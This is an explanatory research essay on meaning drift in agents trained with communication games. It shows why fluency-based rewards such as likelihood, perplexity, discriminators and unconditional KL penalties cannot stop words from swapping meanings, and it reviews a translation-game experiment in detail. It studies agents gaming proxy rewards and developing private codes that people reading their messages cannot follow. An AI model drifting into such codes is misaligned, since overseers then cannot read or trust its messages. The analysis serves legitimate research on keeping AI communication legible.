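# Why perplexity and human-likeness rewards fail to stop meaning drift in agents' messages

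## Fluency rewards and the drift they are meant to stop

Meaning drift occurs when artificial agents, during training, come to use a word or sentence to convey something other than what people take it to mean. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* reports a small case. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained one program to describe a cartoon scene so that another could pick it out of a pair. One description read "the tent is in the tree", which is ordinary English, but the program was using "tree" to mean the ground.

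Researchers usually want people to be able to follow what such agents write, so a common guard against drift is to reward text that looks human. This can be text to which a language model (a program that estimates how likely each next word is) assigns a high probability, text that a classifier labels as human, or text that another language model grades as readable. These are called form-based rewards because they depend only on the text and don't check it against what it describes. A sentence like the one about the tent can earn them and still mislead a human reader.

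The problem first came up in small laboratory games, but it now also affects language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train these models with a reward for a final answer that a program can check. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a small model trained this way on grade-school arithmetic. In its written steps, the model mixed up the cost of a dog, which the problem never stated, with the cost of grooming the dog. Since the reward covered only the answer, it put no pressure on the wording of the earlier steps.

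### The communication game

In a communication game, a speaker sees something and writes a message about it, a listener acts on the message, and both receive the same reward. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, write this as an observation o, a message m = s(o) from the speaker s, an action a = r(m) from the listener r, and a reward R(o, a). In the picture game of Lazaridou and her coauthors, the observation is a pair of pictures, one of which is the target. The message is a description, the action is the listener's choice of picture, and the reward is 1 for the target and −1 for the other picture. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game with the same structure using translation. The speaker translates a French sentence into English, the listener translates the English into German,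 and the speaker's reward increases with the probability the listener assigns to the correct German sentence.

Training usually has two stages, which Lu and colleagues call the standard pipeline for dialogue agents that have a goal. In pretraining, the models learn English by predicting text that people wrote, such as picture captions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the speaker samples a message, the listener acts, and the result earns a reward. The training step then makes the words of that message more probable in that situation if the reward is above the recent average, and less probable if it is below. The listener is often trained alongside the speaker in this stage, so it can adapt to whatever the speaker sends.

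The message m affects the reward R(o, a) only through the action it leads to, so any string of words that gets the listener to choose the right picture earns full reward, whether or not an English speaker could understand it. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, gave their agents a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and messages of up to 14 symbols. That allows about 10^56 full-length messages, hardly any of which would be English sentences.

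Keeping messages close to English can even lower task success. Havrylov and Titov had a listener find one picture among 127 others. Agents that invented their own code succeeded 95.65% of the time. Agents penalized for straying from human captions succeeded 52.51% of the time, the same rate as a listener that read real captions. The comparison puts English at a disadvantage, because people don't write captions to tell one photograph from 127 others, but it does show that a task reward can pull messages away from English.

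Agents that start out with good English also tend to drift. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained negotiators on 5,808 human dialogues about dividing books, hats and balls, then had them negotiate against each other for points. Each negotiator had its own score, so the game was only partly cooperative. When reinforcement learning updated both negotiators, their language diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one negotiator and trained the other to imitate human dialogue for one round after every four reinforcement updates.

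### Three kinds of drift

Messages can go wrong in quite different ways, and Lazaridou and her coauthors separate three.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One of their speakers, trained on the task reward with no guard against drift, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Lu and colleagues cite a milder case in which "is it a cat?" shrinks to "is cat?". A person can still understand the shortened question, so grammar can break down without the meaning changing.

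Semantic drift is a mismatch between the words and the object they describe. In one example, "tree" is used for the ground. In another, a speaker in the translation game began writing "punk" for "child". Messages that drift this way may still be grammatical.

Pragmatic drift is harder to spot because the message can be both fluent and true. In the picture game, one speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture the speaker meant, but the listener trained alongside the speaker chose correctly, so it was getting information from the sentence beyond its ordinary meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to convey something extra, perhaps that the hat was yellow or something about the picture's brightness that no reader would think of.

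Lu and colleagues list functional drift instead of pragmatic drift. In functional drift, the language leads to an unexpected action, as when an agent agrees to one deal and then carries out another. Here, "meaning drift" refers only to semantic and pragmatic drift.

### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model gives each word in a sentence a probability based on the words before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the sentence, and the logarithm of that product is the log-likelihood. Here is the calculation for "Mike has a hat", with invented but plausible probabilities.

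| Word | Probability, given the words before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mike | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| has | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| a | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| hat | 0.04 | −3.219 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0004 | −7.824 |

Longer texts have smaller probabilities because they have more factors, so researchers often prefer a per-word measure such as perplexity. For a text of N words, perplexity is the Nth root of one over the text's probability. For the sentence above, that is the fourth root of 1/0.0004 = 2,500, or about 7.07. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely words. A textbook chapter, *N-gram Language Models*, gives the example of a language with three color words. If all three are equally likely at every step, the perplexity of any text is 3. If the four words in our sentence are scrambled and the model gives each a probability of only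 0.001, the log-likelihood falls to −27.6 and the perplexity rises to 1,000. Among texts of the same length, a higher likelihood always means a lower perplexity.

A likelihood reward pays the speaker in proportion to this logarithm. Lee and colleagues add it to the task reward:

R = task reward + β log p(m)

where p(m) is the probability that a language model gives the message and β sets how much it counts. With β at 0.1, the good sentence loses 0.78 and the scrambled one 2.76, so the speaker has a reason to keep its grammar in order. Lee and colleagues describe the term as a measure of "Englishness". Its only input is the message. They illustrate the weakness with a made-up case in which the speaker should convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and the language model is content with "democracy is a political system".

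Perplexity also depends on which language model computes it. *N-gram Language Models* reports that the same newspaper text has a perplexity of 962 under a model that ignores context and 109 under a model that uses the two preceding words. A model trained on newspapers will also assign a low probability to Shakespeare. "Human-like" therefore means resembling the text the scoring model was trained on.

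Perplexity can also measure how well agents predict human text. Lewis and colleagues found that their negotiating agents' perplexity on held-out human dialogues rose from 5.47 before reinforcement learning to 5.86 after it. They took this as divergence from human language, but warned that the agents might only have changed what they said, with no loss in the quality of their English.

### KL penalties, discriminators and judges

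The KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the model in training for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, use the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

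where x is the prompt, y the text, r the reward for the task, π the model in training and ρ the reference model. Say the reference model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.0004 and training has pushed this up to 0.02. The ratio is 50, its logarithm is 3.91, and with β at 0.1 the sentence costs the model 0.39. Averaged over everything the model writes, the charge comes to β times the divergence.

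Splitting the logarithm in the penalty gives two terms. The first, β log ρ, is a likelihood reward, which on its own is highest for the single most probable sentence. The second, −β log π, rewards the model for spreading its probability over many different texts, which discourages it from producing that sentence every time. Ziegler and colleagues had further reasons for the penalty. They were training on a learned model of human preferences, which was reliable only for text fairly similar to its training data. In their style experiments, they also relied on the penalty to keep the writing coherent and on topic, because they had asked people to judge only the style.

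The penalty's input depends on the reference model. Havrylov and Titov used an unconditional reference model, a language model that scored each message without access to the picture. A conditional one scores the message given the picture, the source sentence or the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues' formula uses a reference conditional on the prompt, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the penalty in that form, calculated over individual tokens (words or pieces of words). An unconditional reference makes the penalty another form-based reward, while a conditional one at least takes into account what the message is about. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty because it is considered too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

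Lazaridou and colleagues use the same two probabilities to measure drift. A low probability from an unconditional model indicates structural drift, and a low probability from a model that takes the target picture as input indicates semantic drift. Neither detects pragmatic drift, because the message "Mike has a hat" was good English and true of the picture. To measure pragmatic drift, they compare how often the trained listener and a human listener find the target.

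A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell human text from machine text or from deliberately corrupted text. Its score for how human a message looks serves as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues similarly used a classifier's output as the reward in one experiment, but theirs was trained to tell positive from negative product reviews. They expected that a model trained to maximize that score without a KL penalty would write incoherent text.

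An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade text, here for readability. The prompt can also include the picture or the source sentence, but grading readability requires neither, and without them the grade is based on the text's form.

### Why the guard looked reasonable

People who write fluent English also use words in their usual senses. Someone who writes "Mike has a hat" under a picture has nearly always seen Mike with a hat. So fluency and shared meaning occur together in a large collection of human text, and a researcher who knew only such text would have little reason to measure them separately. Fluency is also much easier to measure, because a language model can learn from plain text alone, whereas a check on meaning needs pictures, reference translations or people. Lu and colleagues note that training against live people quickly becomes impractical because it takes so many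 rounds.

Early results also encouraged the idea, because the most obvious failure of task-only training was gibberish, and pressure toward probable English reduces it. Havrylov and Titov also measured how much a message depended on its most important word by removing that word and recording the drop in the listener's confidence in the target. The drop was 0.287 for human captions, 0.258 for messages under their KL penalty and 0.193 for the free code. By that measure, the penalized messages worked much more like English, with a few words that convey the content and others that connect them.

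Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe this way of choosing a reward in general terms. A designer pictures some ordinary range of behavior and picks a measure that correlates with the goal inside that range. In one of their examples, the goal is short commutes and the measure is average vehicle speed, which is a sensible choice when people drive normally. When a program trained directly on speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under ordinary driving. Their cases do not include word meanings, so the parallel is an argument rather than a finding, but it is close. Human writing is the ordinary range, fluency is the measure, and reinforcement learning does not require a speaker to stay within that range.

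*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own 1975 version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

Of the several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the one that fits best here is what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes a system out of the region in which the correlation held. Under weak optimization, the failure may not appear. A speaker fresh from pretraining still uses "tree" for trees, and its fluency is a fair sign that a person would understand it. When Havrylov and Titov introduced their penalty in 2017, they called it a weak form of grounding, meaning a weak tie between messages and the things they describe,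 and warned that "red" might come to stand for blue. Their remedy was to train the speaker on real captions of real pictures as well.

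## Why a swap of word meanings can cost nothing: a game with two objects

The smallest game in which "red" can come to stand for blue has two objects and two words. In each round, chance makes one of the objects the target. The speaker sees which one it is and sends either "red" or "blue", and the listener picks an object. Both agents receive the task reward plus a likelihood reward:

R = success + b log p(m)

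where success is 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise, and b is the weight on the likelihood term. Say the language model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4, because "red" is the more common word in its training text. The logarithms are −0.511 and −0.916.

Suppose the two objects are equally frequent. If two agents use the words as English speakers do, they succeed in every round and send each word half the time. The average log-probability is therefore −0.714, and with b = 0.1 the average reward is 0.929.

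Now suppose both agents swap the words. The speaker sends "blue" for the red object, and the listener picks the red object when it receives "blue". The pair still succeeds in every round and sends each word half the time, so the average reward is still 0.929. Training on this reward alone cannot favor the original meanings over the swapped ones. But a person who takes the listener's place will pick the wrong object every time.

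The philosopher David Lewis analyzed such games in his book *Convention* (1969). A speaker and a listener who want the same outcome can settle on any pairing that gives each situation its own signal, which Lewis called a signaling system. He argued that people keep to a convention because they expect others to, even though a different one would have served them equally well. English color words are conventional in this way, and the agents that swapped them have settled on another convention. Neither agent gains by going back to the English meanings alone, because success would drop from 1 to 0 until the other followed.

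The number of alternatives grows quickly as objects are added. With ten equally frequent objects and ten words, there are 3,628,800 ways to give each object its own word. Only one of them matches English, but all of them give full success and the same average likelihood.

### Relabelling in general

The argument extends to messages of any length. Write S(m|o) for the probability that the speaker sends message m when it observes o, and L(a|m) for the probability that the listener responds to m with action a. Take any one-to-one relabelling σ, which replaces each message m with a message σ(m). The new speaker sends σ(m) wherever the old one sent m, and the new listener undoes the relabelling before it acts:

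S′(σ(m)|o) = S(m|o) and L′(a|σ(m)) = L(a|m)

The probability that observation o leads to action a is the sum of S(m|o) L(a|m) over all messages m. Relabelling only changes the order of the terms in this sum, so the action probabilities for each observation and the task reward do not change.

The relabelling may change how often each message occurs, since σ(m) is now as frequent as m used to be. If the frequencies stay the same, so does every reward that depends only on them, including a likelihood reward, a classifier's score, a readability grade, and a perplexity computed over thousands of messages at once. Rewards that score messages one at a time also stay the same if the relabelling only exchanges messages with equal scores. For example, if the language model gave "red" and "blue" the same probability, swapping them would not change a likelihood reward, however often each object appeared.

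This invariance is well known in research on agents that must cooperate with partners they did not train with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define the symmetries of a game as relabellings of its states, observations and actions that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. If both partners apply the same relabelling, their expected reward doesn't change. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses essentially the same definition. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, apply the idea to messages. They note that senders and receivers with different relabellings cannot understand each other, though each does well with the partner it trained with.

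Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lever game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that trained together agreed on one of the 1-point levers and earned full reward, but they failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs, which had agreed on different levers. A person reading a trained speaker's messages is in much the same position as a partner from another run.

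### When one object is more common

The swap is exactly free only under the conditions above, so it is worth asking what it costs when they fail. Let the red object appear with frequency q1 and the blue one with q2, and let p1 and p2 be the probabilities of "red" and "blue" under the language model. The likelihood term averages b(q1 log p1 + q2 log p2) for the English pair and b(q1 log p2 + q2 log p1) for the swapped pair. Subtracting the second from the first gives the cost of the swap:

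b (q1 − q2)(log p1 − log p2)

If the objects' frequencies and the words' probabilities are both 0.6 and 0.4, and b is 0.1, the swap reduces the reward by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.008. Failing a single round loses a full point. If the frequencies and probabilities were both 0.9 and 0.1, the reduction would rise to 0.18, so a likelihood reward does discourage swaps between words whose frequencies are very different. It does little to discourage swaps between words that are about equally common, as many color words, animal names and numbers are.

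The reward can even be slightly higher for the wrong meanings. If the blue object appears in 60% of rounds while "red" remains the more likely word, q1 − q2 is negative, so the swapped pair earns 0.008 more than the English one.

Bullard and colleagues use the same effect constructively. In their game, a robot signals its goal by moving to a place on a grid, and each step uses energy. Some goals come up more often than others. Because both the energy used and the goal frequencies vary, the single best solution is to use the moves that take the least energy for the most common goals. Agents that trained separately can then arrive at the same code. A likelihood reward similarly penalizes improbable words more than probable ones, so it favors the code that gives the most probable words to the most frequent objects. That code matches English only if the objects have the same frequency ranking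 in the game as their names have in the text that trained the language model.

Raising b doesn't solve the problem. In the 0.6 and 0.4 case, the speaker could always send "red" and the listener could always pick the red object. They would succeed in 60% of rounds, and their average log-probability would rise from −0.673 to −0.511. Once b exceeds about 2.5, this strategy earns a higher total reward than communicating. At that point the swap still lowers the total reward by only 0.2, so raising b would end communication well before it made the penalty for the swap large.

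Longer messages allow fewer swaps, because a word's neighbors also affect its probability ("blue fire truck" is less likely than "red fire truck").

### Discriminators and conditional reference models

A discriminator whose only input is the message gives nearly the same result. Suppose people also mention the red object 60% of the time, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and agent messages. While the agents use English, the two sets have the same mix of words, so the discriminator's best estimate is a 0.5 chance that any message is human. After the swap, the agents send "red" only 40% of the time. Out of every 100 "red" messages, 60 now come from people, so "red" scores 0.6 and "blue" scores 0.4. The agents' average score falls from 0.50 to 0.48, which lowers their reward by 0.002 at b = 0.1. If the two objects were equally frequent, the average wouldn't change.

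A KL penalty with an unconditional reference model adds one term to the likelihood reward, which rewards the speaker for spreading its probability over several messages. Swapping the word meanings doesn't change that spread, so the swap changes the speaker's reward by exactly as much under the KL penalty as under the likelihood reward.

A conditional reference model, by contrast, penalizes the swap because its input includes the object. If it gives the right word a probability of 0.95 and the wrong word 0.05, the swap replaces log 0.95 with log 0.05 in every round, a difference of log 19, or 2.94 nats (units of natural logarithm). With b at 0.1, the swap lowers the reward for each message by 0.29, however often each object appears.

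| Form of the extra reward | Frequencies of red and blue objects | Average score with English words | Average score with swapped words | Cost of the swap at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the message alone | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.714 | −0.714 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the message alone | 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.673 | −0.754 | 0.008 |
| Discriminator's score for the message alone | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.002 |
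| Log-probability of the message given the object | any | −0.051 | −2.996 | 0.294 |

The swap doesn't increase success in this game, so the conditional penalty is enough to make English the better choice. In a game where a changed meaning raised the task reward by more than 0.29 per round, the agents would still get a higher total reward by changing it. To outweigh a gain of one point, b would have to be at least 0.34. The protection also depends on how strongly the reference model associates words with objects. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.6 and the wrong word 0.4, the penalty for the swap would be only 0.04.

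Even a well-trained conditional model can only penalize messages that fit the target poorly, so it would not detect the private meaning of "Mike has a hat" in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game.

### What makes agents drift

A swap that doesn't lower the reward won't necessarily happen. Similarly, one of Sullivan and Koller's theorems about language models shows that rewarding only final answers allows unlimited drift, measured as a KL divergence conditional on the prompt, but it doesn't show how far a given training run will drift.

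Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out what happens in a game almost identical to the one above. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the listener pushes a button. Let s be the probability that the speaker sends the message an English speaker would send, and l the probability that the listener acts on a message as an English speaker would. The chance of success is

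s l + (1 − s)(1 − l)

which equals 1 when both are 1 and also when both are 0. Success rises with s at a rate of 2l − 1. So if the listener reads English correctly more than half the time, training moves the speaker toward English, and otherwise it moves the speaker away. The same holds for the listener, with s in place of l.

Jacob and colleagues proved that the pair ends up with English if the starting values of s and l add up to more than 1, and with the swap if they add up to less. For example, a listener that starts out reading English correctly 70% of the time will switch to the opposite reading if its speaker starts at 20%, but will end up with English if the speaker starts at 40%. Two agents that both learned English well in pretraining start with a sum near 2, well above 1. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number each, but it shows that the task reward itself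 can keep meanings stable once both agents know them.

The likelihood reward doesn't push this speaker in either direction. With equally frequent objects, the speaker sends each message half the time whatever the value of s, so the average likelihood never changes. Adding b times the log-probability under the conditional model would instead give a constant push of 0.29 toward English. The speaker would then keep moving toward English unless the listener misread it nearly two times in three.

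One likely reason well-trained agents drift is that real vocabularies have spare words. To exchange "red" and "blue" directly, the agents would have to pass through a stage of misunderstanding, since success is only one half when s and l are both 0.5. Moving a meaning to a word that the game doesn't otherwise need is much easier. Suppose the speaker in Lee and colleagues' translation game that began writing "punk" for "child" at first did so only now and then. A listener training on the same rounds would co-adapt, learning that "punk" also goes with children. Both words would then earn the same task reward, and nothing would push the speaker back to "child". A frozen listener would push it back, because it would go on treating "punk" as it always had.

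Sometimes the task rewards agents for changing what a message means. Jacob and colleagues also trained agents on a strategy game in which one agent gives instructions and another commands an army. Both agents first learned from people's games, then trained together to win. The instructing agent could choose only from the 500 instructions people had used most often, so every message was a well-formed sentence and a fluency reward would have had little to correct.

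The meanings of the unit names still drifted. The researchers sampled instructions to build a named unit and recorded which unit the listener built. The probability of building a different unit, summed over all the unit names, was 2.98, where each name can contribute at most 1. They give no matching figure for the listener before reinforcement learning, so some of this may be error left over from pretraining. Some names shifted more than others, and the researchers think the rules of the game explain why. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so a listener that built a spearman when told to build a swordman tended to do better.

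Pressure to convey more than the words mean can also cause drift. Suppose the red objects come in two sizes, and the language model gives "the red one" and "a red one" a probability of 0.04 each but "the large red one" only 0.004. The agents could use "the red one" for large objects and "a red one" for small ones. They would succeed every time, and for large objects their reward would be 0.23 higher per message at b = 0.1 than if they named the size. A person would understand both phrases but would have to guess the size. Here the likelihood reward favors the private code because the common phrases are more probable than the precise one. A conditional reference model would not stop this drift, since both phrases are true of both objects.

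Lazaridou and colleagues compare such arrangements to the "pacts" that people form in conversation when they settle on a shared name for something. There is also some evidence of the pressure toward common words. Lee and colleagues found that a speaker trained with a likelihood reward used fewer distinct words and relied more on frequent ones, although this doesn't show that those words carried any extra meaning.

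### Agents that learned English only from word statistics

Havrylov and Titov warned about swapping "red" and "blue" and thought words were unlikely to keep their original meanings under their penalty, so their picture game is a good place to look for the swap in practice. Their agents had no pretraining. The agents' only contact with English was the penalty's unconditional language model, which was trained on captions of other photographs, so they started with no knowledge of what "red" meant for training to preserve.

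They also describe the setup in statistical terms, treating the message as a hidden code for the picture and the language model as a prior over codes. The prior specifies how common each code is before anyone has seen the picture, so it contains no information about which code belongs to which picture.

Their results don't show whether such swaps took place. The penalized agents found the target exactly as often as a listener that had trained on human captions and was reading captions. This match doesn't establish that the agents used words as people do, because the penalized speaker's messages went to a listener that had trained with it, and the two would have scored exactly the same if both had swapped the same word meanings.

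The same limitation applies to the test of removing a message's most important word, in which the penalized messages came close to human captions. If both agents swapped "red" and "blue", removing either word would lower the listener's confidence by as much as it did before the swap. The result is evidence that a few words carried most of the content, as in English, but it doesn't show that those words had their English meanings.

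Havrylov and Titov could have tested their listener trained on human captions, which had learned what "red" means to people, on the penalized agents' messages. A low success rate would have suggested that the meanings had changed. They report no such test, so the swap of "red" and "blue" they described remains only a possibility.

### In what sense this is Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once people optimize it. In the two-object game, the goal is a message that would lead a person to pick the right object, and the measure is the score for the message's form.

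In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that Goodhart's law is very weak when the error is normally distributed, but that when extreme errors are common, the goal can get worse as the score rises among the top scorers. Neither result describes the swap, because the English pair and the swapped pair have the same score, so choosing the higher score cannot select for error.

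Extremal Goodhart explains why trouble appears only after training has taken the agents away from human habits, but it fits the two-object game imperfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes once the measure passes some threshold. The swapped pair's score, however, is ordinary. Their pairing of words with objects has become unusual, and the score doesn't measure that.

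Causal Goodhart comes closer to explaining why fluency and meaning can separate. In one version, the two share a cause: fluency and ordinary meaning go together in human writing because both come from knowing English, and neither produces the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with the length and quality of answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length will produce longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions that change only the measure, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. A likelihood reward can likewise raise the probability of the text without teaching the speaker what the words mean.

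In adversarial Goodhart, an agent has a different goal from the person who set the measure. In one variety, named after a story about a bounty on cobras that led people to breed them, the person in charge adds the measure to the agent's own goal as an incentive. The reward R = success + b log p(m) has this form. The agents aim to succeed with each other, while the designer wants them to succeed with people. But the label adds little to the causal explanation, because nothing in the game requires the agents to deceive anyone.

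With two equally frequent objects, the likelihood term has the same average for English and for the swap before any training begins. It never contained any information about which word went with which object, so it was the wrong measure from the start. This is arguably not Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* describes as an effect in which optimization amplifies slight differences between what people ask for and what they want. On that description, a good measure becomes a bad one under optimization.

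When people write fluent text, its fluency is good evidence that the words have their usual meanings. It is therefore accurate to say that fluency and meaning were related among human writers, and that the relationship collapsed when training produced speakers unlike them. But among all the codes that would earn full reward in the two-object game, fluency is no evidence that words have their usual meanings. Those codes are the relevant group for someone choosing a reward, because training can end up with any of them.

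The two views also suggest different remedies. If the only problem were too much optimization, stopping training earlier or taking smaller steps would solve it. These measures can help agents that begin with good English, because they keep the agents close to where they started. But that protection comes from pretraining. When the two objects are equally frequent, a pair of agents that began with the word meanings swapped would earn the same likelihood reward, and the reward would keep them there just as well.

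## A translation game rewarded for plausible English

In Lee, Cho and Kiela's translation game, two agents translate French into German through English messages. Both learn English in pretraining, so a likelihood reward only has to preserve what they already know, which should be easy.

### How the game works

Lee and colleagues first taught both agents to translate by training them on transcripts of TED talks. The agents then played the game on Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 photographs, each captioned in several languages. Each agent was a small recurrent network with a single layer of 256 units, which processed a sentence one piece at a time.

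With the likelihood reward added, the speaker receives

R = log p(German | message) + β log p(message)

The first probability comes from the listener and the second from a language model. The researchers tried four language models: one trained on Wikipedia articles, two on different collections of photo captions, and one on all three sources.

The grounding reward replaces the second term with one that depends on the photograph:

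R = log p(German | message) + β log p(photograph | message)

This probability comes from an image-caption scorer, a model trained to match photographs with their captions. The speaker never sees the photograph, but it gets a higher reward when the scorer can match its English to the correct photograph. Writing "blue" for a red jacket can therefore lower the reward. The researchers tested each term alone and both together.

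Without a length limit, the speaker had no incentive to end a message and tended to repeat the same word, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of the French sentence. They also tried giving the likelihood reward after each word instead of once per sentence, but this worked worse. They suspected that the speaker had optimized for this more frequent reward rather than for the task.

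Drift is hard to measure in most communication games because there is no correct message to compare the agents' messages with. In this game, every French caption has an English counterpart, which the agents never see during training. The French, English and German captions describe the same photograph, so a speaker whose English has not drifted should still produce something close to the English caption.

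### What BLEU measures

Lee and colleagues measured that closeness with BLEU, a standard score for machine translation. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, BLEU starts from the fraction of a translation's words that also appear in a human reference translation, then takes the same fraction for runs of two, three and four words. A word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating it doesn't help. The score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply it by 100.

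Here are the scores of four invented messages against the reference "a child is sitting on a large rock".

| Message | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a kid is sitting on a large rock | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 70.7 |
| a punk is sitting on a large rock | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 70.7 |
| a punk is sitting on a large bench | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 54.1 |
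| child sitting on large rock | 5/5 | 2/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

A harmless synonym lowers the score as much as a wrong word. The last message keeps the child, the sitting and the rock but scores zero because, without the small words, it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before taking the mean, so one such sentence doesn't reduce the overall score to zero, but missing grammar still lowers it a great deal.

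Papineni and colleagues found that single-word matches best predicted whether people thought a translation conveyed the right content, while longer matches were more closely associated with fluency. BLEU combines both kinds of match. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026) notes that scores based on word overlap give too little credit to legitimate rewording and agree less well with human ratings than newer, learned scores do.

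BLEU still has an advantage over a likelihood reward, because it compares the message with a reference that has the right meaning. Lee and colleagues' made-up message, "democracy is a political system", would score close to zero against a reference about two elephants and a lion.

### What happened to the English

The table gives the scores on Multi30k. For speakers trained in the game, each score is the average of three runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation in brackets.

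| Training | Language model's text | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | none | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener trained, speaker frozen | none | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | none | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
| Task and grounding | none | 14.20 (1.58) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| Task and likelihood | Wikipedia | 21.63 (1.25) | 26.88 (0.12) |
| Task and likelihood | MS COCO captions | 25.05 (1.40) | 27.66 (0.34) |
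| Task and likelihood | Flickr30k captions | 24.85 (1.14) | 27.60 (0.27) |
| Task and likelihood | all three | 23.60 (1.05) | 27.67 (0.39) |
| Task, likelihood and grounding | Wikipedia | 23.65 (1.91) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| Task, likelihood and grounding | MS COCO captions | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Task, likelihood and grounding | Flickr30k captions | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| Task, likelihood and grounding | all three | 24.75 (0.40) | 28.08 (0.73) |

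With the task reward alone, the German improved by 8.2 points and the English fell by 14.8. Most of the German improvement didn't depend on changing the English, because the listener gained 6.1 points just by getting used to captions while the speaker stayed frozen. Training the speaker as well added only 2.1 points to the German and cut the speaker's English score by more than half.

The likelihood reward recovered between 9.3 and 12.7 of the 14.8 lost points, far more than the variation between runs, so it greatly reduced drift as measured by BLEU. It also raised the German score by 2.4 to 3.2 points, whereas staying close to English had lowered success in Havrylov and Titov's picture game. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards in their game narrowed the possible codes to a more stable set. The listener already knew how to read English, which probably also helped.

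Some of the recovered points may reflect style, though. The speaker had learned its English from talks, and the references were captions. A language model trained on captions favors phrases like "a man in a" whatever the photograph shows, and those phrases match many references. This could explain part of the caption models' 3-point advantage over the Wikipedia model. A speaker could also lose some meanings and still gain points by sounding more like a caption, so 27.18 isn't an upper limit on the score.

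### Where the likelihood reward acted

To see which words had come back, Lee and colleagues looked at each part of speech separately. For each noun in the reference, for example, they checked whether the speaker had produced the same noun.

| Kind of word | Task reward only | With likelihood | With likelihood and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | .22 | .55 | .62 |
| Periods | .36 | .84 | .88 |
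| Determiners, such as "a" and "the" | .57 | .72 | .74 |
| Nouns | .38 | .39 | .43 |
| Verbs | .17 | .18 | .26 |
| Adjectives | .32 | .21 | .33 |
| Adverbs | .26 | .25 | .29 |

The likelihood reward brought back function words, but nouns and verbs barely changed in frequency, and adjectives became rarer. This is expected because the language model scores the message alone. It can detect a missing "the" from the neighboring words, but it can't check whether a noun matches the French sentence.

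Lee and colleagues don't explain the fall in adjectives. One plausible reason is that English grammar rarely requires them, so a speaker can drop an improbable adjective and still write a fluent sentence. In one example that fits this explanation, the reference describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The speaker trained on the task reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The speaker with the likelihood reward wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is much better English but omits the jacket's color. With grounding added, the speaker described the jacket as black.

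Lee and colleagues computed these figures on the talks, not the captions the agents trained on, so the speaker may have lost some of the missing words because captions never required them. They give no standard deviations and no figures for the speaker before the game, and their exact-match scoring counts "kid" for "child" as a failure. A change from .38 to .39 is therefore meaningless, but the jump in periods from .36 to .84 is too large to dismiss, and the drop in adjectives from .32 to .21 is at least suggestive.

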